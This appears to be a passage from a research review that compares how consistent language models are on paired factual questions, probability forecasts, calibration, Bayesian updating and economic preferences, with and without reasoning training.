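| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | Yes | 0.04% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | Yes | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 0.37% |
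| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14% |

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 comes closest to testing the effect of training, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1 contradicted itself on 18 pairs and V3 on about 60. Arcuschin and colleagues prompted every model to reason step by step, so V3 also wrote out its reasoning. The gap therefore can't arise simply because R1 reasoned and V3 answered immediately. They also found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and the rate of contradictions. But R1 went through other stages of training besides RLVR, so RLVR may not be responsible for the difference.

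A model can reach a low rate without reasoning training. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, matched R1. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain low rates. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate on these questions as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, but contradicted itself on only 0.45 percent of pairs.

Part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement with thinking came from declining to answer, since a model that declines both questions in a pair can't contradict itself. With the short thinking budget, it gave at least one non-answer in ten attempts on 27.1 percent of the questions. With the long budget, that share fell to 6.5 percent and the number of contradictory pairs rose from 2 to 12. After reading some of the responses, Arcuschin and colleagues concluded that the longer reasoning had led the model to invent grounds for answering questions it had declined with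 the short budget.

The opposite happened to GPT-5.4 in CRTBench, where more reasoning led to more non-answers. The tests also treat non-answers differently. CRTBench's key gives its quantifier questions definite answers, so hedging lowers the score, whereas hedging on an obscure film is often honest.

In a separate trial, Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, about two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. When they asked whether *Taal* came out later, it answered yes in all 25 attempts. When they asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later, it answered yes in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it placed the other film before or after that year, depending on which made the answer yes. When they asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model answered that it didn't know with thinking off, but gave dates from 1987 to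 2013 with thinking on.

The lowest rates in the table are too small to rank models reliably. One of the researchers checked a sample of the final pairs and judged 2.0 percent of them ambiguous. That is higher than the contradiction rate of any reasoning model in the table, so some of the remaining contradictions may be fair answers to unclear questions. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on whether the city of Mérida is smaller than the city of Pavlohrad, and published figures for Mérida's area range from about 27 to 59 square kilometers. Ambiguity can hardly explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49 percent.

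Allowing models to answer "N/A" helped some of them a lot. The rate for ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o used in OpenAI's chatbot, fell from 0.49 to 0.06 percent. GPT-4o-mini barely improved, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking got slightly worse.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Newer models still fail on some very easy questions. In November 2026, Google researchers published a benchmark of 544 such questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

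Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading developers. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get every variant in a family right on repeated attempts, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer the questions but did not do so every time.

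The errors were not spread evenly across question families. If a model with 97 percent accuracy made its errors at random, it would answer four variants correctly twice each only 78 percent of the time. The five models averaged 85.8 percent on a requirement at least that strict, so they must have answered most families reliably and had repeated trouble with a few, much like the trained models in Yao and colleagues' mathematics test.

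Models differed far more in reliability than in their best performance. All 12 models compared, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored at least 98.5 percent when one success in four tries was enough, but their strict scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Like the CRTBench score, the strict score mixes consistency with accuracy.

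Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31 percent of wrong answers, and miscounting objects made up 23 percent. Images appear in 58 percent of the questions (316 of 544), so these errors are more common than the mix of questions alone would suggest.

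Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model can work through a double negation step by step, but if it miscounts the mugs in a picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong number.

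## Do probability judgments and forecasts become coherent?

Anyone can test a model's forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known, by checking whether they contradict each other. A single forecast is hard to fault even after the outcome is known, since neither rain nor a dry day would disprove a 40 percent chance of rain.

The study closest to a before-and-after test used training that rewarded forecasting, so it can't show whether training on mathematics makes forecasts more coherent. The other evidence comes from comparing released models, switching thinking on and off, and studying how a right-or-wrong reward changes a model's stated confidence.

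### Betting against a model

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar use the size of the guaranteed profit, the arbitrage profit, as their measure of incoherence. They treat each probability as a price. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.40, a bettor can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the event happens, or sell such a ticket for the same price. The arbitrage profit is

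max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a sale. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sizes of the stakes may add up to no more than 1, because otherwise a bettor could multiply any profit without limit.

In the contradictory stock forecast described earlier, the exact probabilities were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If the stock moves a little in either direction, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the purchased tickets and pays out the same amount on the one sold. If it moves a lot, no ticket pays.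 Either way, the bettor keeps 0.0111 per unit staked.

The same number can be defined without betting, as the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one probability moves. Here, moving each figure by 0.0111, to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, removes the contradiction apart from rounding. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, because each extra event gives the bettor another possible bet.

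### Fifteen models and fourteen questions

Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, relative to the stock's recent volatility. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. For 100 stock-date pairs, they asked about each event in its own session, as unconnected users might.

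The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means the largest change any forecast needed averaged about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this link is mathematical, because incoherent forecasts can always be corrected in a way that lowers their total squared error whatever the outcome. The improvement can be small, however. It is about 0.0004 in the worked example, and a profit of 0.199 over 14 events guarantees an improvement of only about 0.003 in the average Brier score. The correlation may also arise simply because better models are better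 at both coherence and accuracy.

Even GPT-OSS-120B was not fully coherent. Its profit reached at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, while rounding could account for no more than 0.00005. It was also less coherent when the events had richer logical links. Andrews and Sarkar compared question sets of equal size that differed in whether the joint events added up to one of the single events. When they did, average profit was 0.001 higher for questions joining two stocks and 0.002 higher for questions joining two days.

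The ranking compares released models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made any of them more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar ran their more detailed experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent.

### Asked together and asked apart

When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell to about the size of rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence. Pairing events without such a tight logical link increased it, so asking more questions at once isn't enough. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little.

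Irrelevant remarks made the separate answers less coherent, in the worst case by about a factor of ten. Andrews and Sarkar added notes saying, for example, that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 percent. Incoherence rose most with a note expressing optimism about the stock and one giving a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. A hint of 70 percent probably reduces coherence because it accompanies every question. If it increases the forecasts for both a rise and a fall, the two will add up to more than 1.

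Useful information didn't always help either. A table showing how often recent returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count the returns itself made them much less coherent. One possible reason is that the table gives every session the same starting figures, while the model's own counts can differ between sessions. Adding a recent news headline about the company also made the forecasts considerably less coherent.

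Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast between asking questions about world events separately and asking them together. They wrote 30 scenarios in which the probabilities should add up to 1, fall as a threshold gets harder to reach, or stay the same when the question is reworded. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the scenarios produced contradictory answers when the questions were asked in separate chats. The table shows some of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a low level of reasoning.

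| Event | Probability | Related event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins | 55% |
| Russia holds at least 70% of Donbass in late October 2026 | 60% | Russia holds at least 75% | 80% |
| Nvidia's stock closes below $150 at some point in 2026 | 80% | It closes below $140 | 90% |
| An India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

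When the questions followed each other in one chat, Gemini contradicted itself in 10 percent of the scenarios, and Google's Gemma-4-31B in one of the 30.

The rate for separate chats is probably somewhat too high, because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. Also, one pair of supposedly equivalent questions uses "block" in one version and "strike down" in the other, though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But chance and loose wording can hardly explain why a model gave a higher probability to holding 75 percent of a region than to holding 70 percent.

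Both studies suggest that models can apply the rules of probability to forecasts they can see, but that their forecasts do not stay coherent across separate sessions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that a model queried separately for each event has no mechanism for making its forecasts agree, and proposes a repair. The good results within one chat may also require very little understanding. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that a model that sees all the candidate answers can make its confidences add up by simple arithmetic. For example, after giving a Democrat 50 percent, it only has to subtract that from 100 to get the remaining probability.

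### Ten checks on forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar test every implication of the probability axioms for a fixed set of events. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead test ten rules, which lets them use questions on almost any subject. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a language model write logically related questions, and asked the forecaster each question separately.

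Their arbitrage measure also differs. The bettor trades against an automated market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades, which makes errors near 0 and 1 more expensive. For an event with stated probability p and its negation with stated probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × log( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) )

On Paleka and colleagues' measure, forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation give a profit of about 0.010, the threshold at which they count a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, although their sum is also 0.1 away from 1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs, so profits from the two studies are not comparable.

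OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often violated the rules. On the prediction-market questions, it failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 56 percent of the paraphrase checks, but only 24 percent of the checks on the probability of two events both happening. Newer models are also uneven. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts in only 0 to 10 percent of cases. But on questions where the probability should only rise or only fall as a dose increases, they got the direction wrong in 28 to 33 percent of comparisons.

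Paleka and colleagues found that some consistency checks track accuracy across forecasters much better than others. On the prediction-market questions, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For violations of the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions from news articles, so a more accurate forecaster can be less consistent on negation.

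### A model before and after learning to forecast

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ran the ten checks on one model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, with GRPO to produce OpenForecaster-8B. The training data were about 52,000 free-form questions made from news articles (for example, who will become a country's next prime minister) and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

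For a free-form question, the model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. The reward is

2 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right

−q² if it is wrong

At q = 0.8, a right answer scores 1.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. The model gets the highest average reward by reporting q = c, where c is the guess's true chance of being right. That highest average is c + c². Without the full point that the reward includes for a correct answer, it would be only c². A guess with a 5 percent chance would then earn an average of 0.0025 instead of 0.0525, leaving almost no incentive to try. In line with this, a model trained without the extra point answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for one trained with it.

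For yes-or-no questions, the reward is the negative squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. All these rewards score each forecast separately, but they could still produce coherence, because the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, and true probabilities can't contradict each other. Similarly, accuracy in mathematics guarantees a minimum level of consistency.

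The table shows the average arbitrage profit on questions about events up to 2028. P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens.

| Check | Rule for coherent forecasts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
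| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
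| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| All ten | | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Nine of the ten checks improved. Without the negation check, the average profit would have fallen by about 25 percent. The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44 percent, but the results of the individual checks support the 15 percent in the table. Paleka and colleagues' other measure compares the violations with the scatter expected from a forecaster who samples possible futures at random. By that measure, the overall improvement was only 4 percent, and the "or" check got 28 percent worse.

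The negation result is also bad in absolute terms. A bettor could make a profit of 0.043 from forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.70 for its negation. The average profit after training was 0.063, which corresponds to forecasts of 0.50 and 0.74.

Any explanation is conjecture, because Chandak and colleagues report the size of the violations but not whether the two forecasts added up to too much or too little. Training may have lowered the model's probabilities in general. Nearly all the training questions were free-form, where even the best guess often has a small chance of being right. If the model also gave lower probabilities on yes-or-no questions, its forecasts for an event and its negation would both be too low. Halving every probability, for instance, would break the negation rule but not the paraphrase, consequence, "and-or" or "but" rules. It would also break the conditional and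 expected-evidence rules, and results on those checks improved by only 3 to 18 percent. The results fit this explanation, but they might also fit others, such as a lack of negatively worded questions in training.

Models without this training also handle negation inconsistently. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model from the same family, on 480 statements and their negations with thinking off. They first calculated its probabilities from the first token of each answer. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.293 on average, mostly because it was too low. In 196 pairs, the model leaned towards "no" on both. When the researchers asked for a written probability instead, the sum was off by 0.122 on average and tended to be too high.

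OpenForecaster-8B shows that rewarding single forecasts can make forecasts more coherent with each other, unevenly and by a modest amount. But forecasting was the rewarded domain, and only the relations between forecasts went unrewarded. The result therefore says little about whether training on mathematics would do the same. (Andrews suggests penalizing incoherence directly during training in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).)

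### From one kind of question to another

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether forecasting skill carries over between question formats. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 free-form questions, or 10,000 of each. They scored answers to new free-form questions with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a model that always reports zero confidence gets 0. The original model scored −0.009. Free-form training raised this to 0.086 and mixed training to 0.065, but yes-or-no training only to 0.004. Free-form training alone did not improve results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

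The comparison is imperfect because the yes-or-no training questions covered the previous five years, so the model may have already known some outcomes and learned to recall them instead of forecasting. Still, if practice at naming the likely winner of an election doesn't make a model better at judging whether a given candidate will win, practice at algebra probably won't help much either.

Calibration carried over better to other tasks. A model is calibrated if about 70 percent of the things it calls 70 percent likely turn out to be true. Training on forecasting improved the model's calibration on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning.

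Good calibration does not guarantee coherence. Suppose it rains on 10 percent of the days that look dry and 50 percent of the days that look wet, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecaster asked for the probability of rain might say 30 percent every day, which matches the overall frequency. Asked for the probability of no rain, the same forecaster might look outside and say 90 percent on dry-looking days and 50 percent on wet-looking ones. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 120 percent on dry-looking days and 80 percent on wet-looking ones, instead of 100 percent.

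*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that common methods of reducing calibration error left logical violations unchanged. Models were less confident about the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a learned reward model, both made confidence estimates more useful but did not make them coherent.

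### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and it doesn't reward a model for admitting doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects stated confidence. They trained copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 15,000 mathematics problems. One copy received the usual right-or-wrong reward. For another, they subtracted from this reward the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They tested all the models on mathematics and on five other sets of questions about facts, common sense and science. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

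| Training | Accuracy in mathematics | Calibration error in mathematics | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with confidence term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training on mathematics with the ordinary reward made stated probabilities better calibrated in mathematics but slightly worse calibrated in unrewarded domains, even though accuracy in those domains rose by almost 5 points.

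The results were similar when Damani and colleagues trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The ordinary reward cut calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on other tests. The trained model seems to have reported near-certainty almost every time. It got 37.0 percent of the HotpotQA questions wrong. With that error rate, a model that always reported certainty would have a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37, and its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. All three match the measured results. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because more answers were right, without the model learning to report lower confidence when it was likely to be wrong.

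Other studies have found similar results. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of forecasts, the model's score for calibrated forecasting fell below what it would have received by always reporting zero confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

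Some of the damage to calibration may come from how researchers ask the question. The ordinary reward didn't train the model to state its confidence, so Damani and colleagues added a sentence to the end of its answer prompting for a number. When they told the HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on other tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. The base model didn't get the same instruction, so the comparison is uneven, but the harm outside the training domain was at least partly reversible without more training.

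Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences in rival answers to a question add up to no more than 1, as they should when only one answer can be right. They asked the model the same question several times, averaged the confidence it gave each distinct answer, and added the averages. If a model sometimes answers "Lyon" with a confidence of 0.9 and sometimes "Paris" with 0.8, the total is 1.7.

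On HotpotQA, the totals of the model trained on that dataset with the confidence term clustered around 1. On other tests, its totals exceeded 1, but by much less than those of the model trained with the ordinary reward. Again, a reward that scored each answer separately made the answers more consistent with one another, though the improvement was smaller outside the training domain.

If a model is always nearly certain, the total is roughly the number of different answers it gives. RLVR can therefore lower the total just by making repeated attempts agree more often. A falling total doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to divide its confidence between rival answers.

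### Updating on evidence with and without thinking

Coherent beliefs should also change in a particular way when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says that

new probability of a hypothesis ∝ old probability × chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

and the results are then scaled to add up to 1. Filbry and colleagues tested this with ProteinWorld, a set of invented proteins and laboratory measurements that no model could have met in its training text. In one case, a model had to identify a protein from four candidates, all equally likely at the start. The prompt gave the range of values that each protein tends to produce, followed by one measurement. Two candidates fitted the measurement so badly that their chances were almost zero. For the other two, the measurement had a likelihood of 0.354 under one and 0.012 under the other, so the better candidate should end up with 0.354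 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.

Gemma-4-31B gave the right protein a probability of 0.643 with thinking off and exactly 0.967 with thinking on. Without thinking, it picked the right protein, but its probability was far too low. This was typical of newer models, while older models' answers were close to guesses. With thinking on, the three models with a thinking mode came close to the correct probabilities however many measurements they received. Most of their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or answers that were cut off at the length limit.

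The improvement is large, but the task is close to a mathematics problem. The prompt supplied every number and formula the model needed in one conversation, and thinking gave it room to do the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma also had some reasoning available, but they still contradicted themselves about elections and stock prices in separate chats.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, a model can't calculate the probabilities by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly set out to simulate many random cases, but it had no way to run a simulation, so it made up the results. It gave one protein a probability of 85 percent, when the correct probability was 26 percent. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave that protein 27 percent.

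They also used Twenty Questions to test whether a model's overall judgment matches its judgments on single questions. The model rated how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far. Separately, it estimated the chance of each answer for each animal, such as the chance that a shark swims, and the researchers combined these estimates with Bayes' rule. Thinking brought the overall ratings much closer to the combined estimates, and Gemma's stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

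This is better evidence for consistency between separate judgments, but most questions about animals have right answers, so the judgments may agree simply because more of them are correct. Filbry and colleagues also used different measures, taking token probabilities from models without thinking and written probabilities from models with it. Li, He and Li's results for negation show how far these measures can differ within one model.

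Once a model is already reasoning, more reasoning does not reliably make its answers more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected-evidence check. The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. That could reflect other differences between the models, but within each model, wordings of the same question that drew out more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

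## Are preferences and moral judgments more consistent in reasoning models?

Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but nothing can settle whether a person should take a sure $45 over an even chance of $100, or whether disloyalty is worse than disrespect. A model therefore can't become more consistent on these questions just by becoming more accurate, which makes them the hardest test of transfer. The study that comes closest to a before-and-after test of RLVR found no systematic effect. Most of the other studies compare released models or switch thinking on and off.

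### Four axioms

Economists usually call preferences coherent if they satisfy four axioms that go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms apply to choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
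- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both L and M, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

An agent that obeys all four axioms chooses as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. The axioms don't restrict what the agent values.

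Suppose a model prefers a trip to Rome over Paris, Paris over Oslo, and Oslo over Rome. It holds a ticket to Rome and will pay a dollar to swap any ticket for one it likes better. It swaps Rome for Oslo, Oslo for Paris, and Paris for Rome, and ends up with its original ticket and three dollars less. No set of utilities can produce this cycle. But only two of the eight ways to answer three such comparisons are cycles, so a model that guessed at random would avoid a cycle 75 percent of the time.

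### The axioms with thinking on and off

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) built a test for each axiom and scored models by the share of decisions that satisfied it. They tested several model families, including Qwen3 and the open model Olmo 3.

| Axiom | Test | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options in both orders | Refusing to compare them, or a choice that depends on the order |
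| Transitivity | All three pairings of three options | A cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10 whose odds improve in steps of 5 points | Switching between the two more than once |
| Independence | Two options, then the same two mixed with a third | A reversed preference |

Models that wrote out their thinking before answering scored higher across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without thinking often fail even these basic requirements, and used only thinking models to estimate preferences in the rest of the paper.

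They then tried to disturb the preferences with anger, joy, sadness and fear, either by prompting the model to pretend to feel the emotion or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activations. Both methods lowered the axiom scores modestly, and stronger doses lowered them more.

The choices changed much more than the scores. When prompted to feel fear, Qwen3-4B rejected nearly every gamble in one experiment, regardless of its value. An agent that always chooses the safe option can still be consistent, which may be why the scores fell so little. In another case, the model, again prompted to feel fear, had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble that would save either three lives or five. It calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but cited the risk of saving nobody and chose to save one.

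### How much of this is arithmetic?

An agent that calculates the expected value of each option and picks the highest will satisfy all four axioms. Thinking may therefore raise the scores only because it lets a model do the arithmetic, as it did in Filbry and colleagues' protein test.

The continuity and independence tests can't rule this out, because their prompts tell the model to maximize its money. In the continuity test, the gamble is worth $10 + $20 × p, where p is the chance of winning $30. A model that calculates this value will switch once, at 50 percent.

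The completeness and transitivity tests are fairer, since they don't always set a goal and some of their questions are moral. In one set, the three options are telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth when it leads to a death, and staying silent when it leads to a death. Ranking them requires no calculation, but the set is hard to fail because a model that ranks the lie above both other options can't produce a cycle, however it ranks those two. Tak and colleagues pool economic and moral questions when they score each axiom, so their scores don't show how much thinking helped with the moral ones.

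Some of Tak and colleagues' other results suggest that thinking helps less when a question includes no formula. Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, and other thinking models tended to do the same. If a model would pay $6 for a mug and sell it for $5, a trader could sell it the mug, buy it back, and make a dollar each time. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful makes them reluctant to ask for a high price.

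*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options, the framing and the kind of explanation requested. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoff. For conversational models from the same companies, the correlations were below 0.5. The order of the options also strongly influenced the conversational models but had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

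They also report that reasoning models are far more consistent between gains and losses, but their measure assumes that choices should follow expected value. It counts a model as consistent if its choice reverses when every gain becomes a loss of the same size. Someone who dislikes risk might take a sure $45 over a 50% chance of $100, and also accept a sure loss of $45 over a 50% chance of losing $100. Both choices fit a single utility function, but this person gets the lowest possible score because they pick the sure option twice. An agent that maximizes expected value takes the gamble in the first case and the sure loss in the second, so it gets the highest score.

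When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, all the models moved away from maximizing expected payoff. The shift was moderate in the leading reasoning models but large in most of the open ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, had almost always picked the gamble it valued more when the odds were stated, but with the lists its reliability score for gains fell from 1,000, the maximum, to 7. A stable preference for money should have survived the change, so much of this model's consistency probably depended on being given odds it could multiply by the payoffs.

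### Which stage of training matters

Ge and colleagues also compared the conversational and reasoning-trained versions of open models from three families. In each family, the reasoning version behaved more like a maximizer of expected payoff, and they concluded that training in mathematical reasoning causes this difference.

To find out which training stage was responsible, Ge and colleagues tested versions of open models saved after each one: SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Neither of the last two stages had a systematic effect. The conversational and reasoning versions of Olmo-3-7B start from the same base model, so they suggest that the two versions diverge during SFT.

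This is the closest available test of RLVR's effect on preferences, and it provides no evidence that RLVR made them more consistent. However, the test used only three pairs of gambles, and a model that already maximizes expected payoff after SFT has little room to improve. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed indirectly, if the SFT examples came from a model trained with it.

### When every option has the same expected value

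In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave every option the same expected value, so calculating it gave no reason to prefer one over another. In one scenario, a coach with two minutes left in a championship game chooses between a safe plan, a moderate one and an all-out attack. The five models tested chose the safe plan 89 percent of the time when the game was tied and the all-out attack 86 percent of the time when the team was 15 points behind.

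Thinking made no systematic difference to the framing effect. Payne scored each choice from 0 for the safe option to 2 for the riskiest, and compared the average scores under the two framings. For Claude Sonnet 4, the absolute difference averaged 0.57 over seven scenarios, both with thinking off and with it on. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly calculated the expected values in about 85 percent of the military scenarios, yet still tended to take more risks when the scenario described a loss.

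Some of these changes are reasonable. A team that is 15 points down has less to lose than a tied team, so the two versions of the game differ in more than wording. The scenarios therefore overstate how inconsistent the models are, but they suggest that the story around a gamble still affects a model's choices when it thinks first.

When the story was replaced with symbols, GPT-4o and o3 were indifferent between the options every time. In its working, o3 treated the value of an outcome as proportional to its size, which implies indifference. Payne takes this result as proof that the bias comes from language, but one would expect the same result if the models had recognized a mathematics problem.

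### A third option that should not matter

Models can have fairly orderly preferences between investments without thinking. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models, none of them in a thinking mode, to choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a measure of risk, and to answer with a single letter. On three-way comparisons that could reveal a cycle, eleven of the twelve were consistent more than 95 percent of the time, so thinking could hardly have improved their scores. Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent 86 percent of the time.

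The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom above. It requires that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, leave the odds between those two unchanged. Buchanan and Foster score it with

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 means no change. The averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn an even choice into one the model makes 94 percent of the time.

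The index also penalizes strong preferences. Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished between good and bad portfolios, so its odds could change little. Gemma 4's choices responded almost forty times as strongly to a portfolio's value, and among the seven open models in the study, those with stronger responses generally scored lower. The ranking therefore reflects how firmly the models choose as much as how stable their choices are. Buchanan and Foster add that the third option usually leaves the order of preference unchanged, so the shift in odds affects actual choices mainly when the first two portfolios are close in value.

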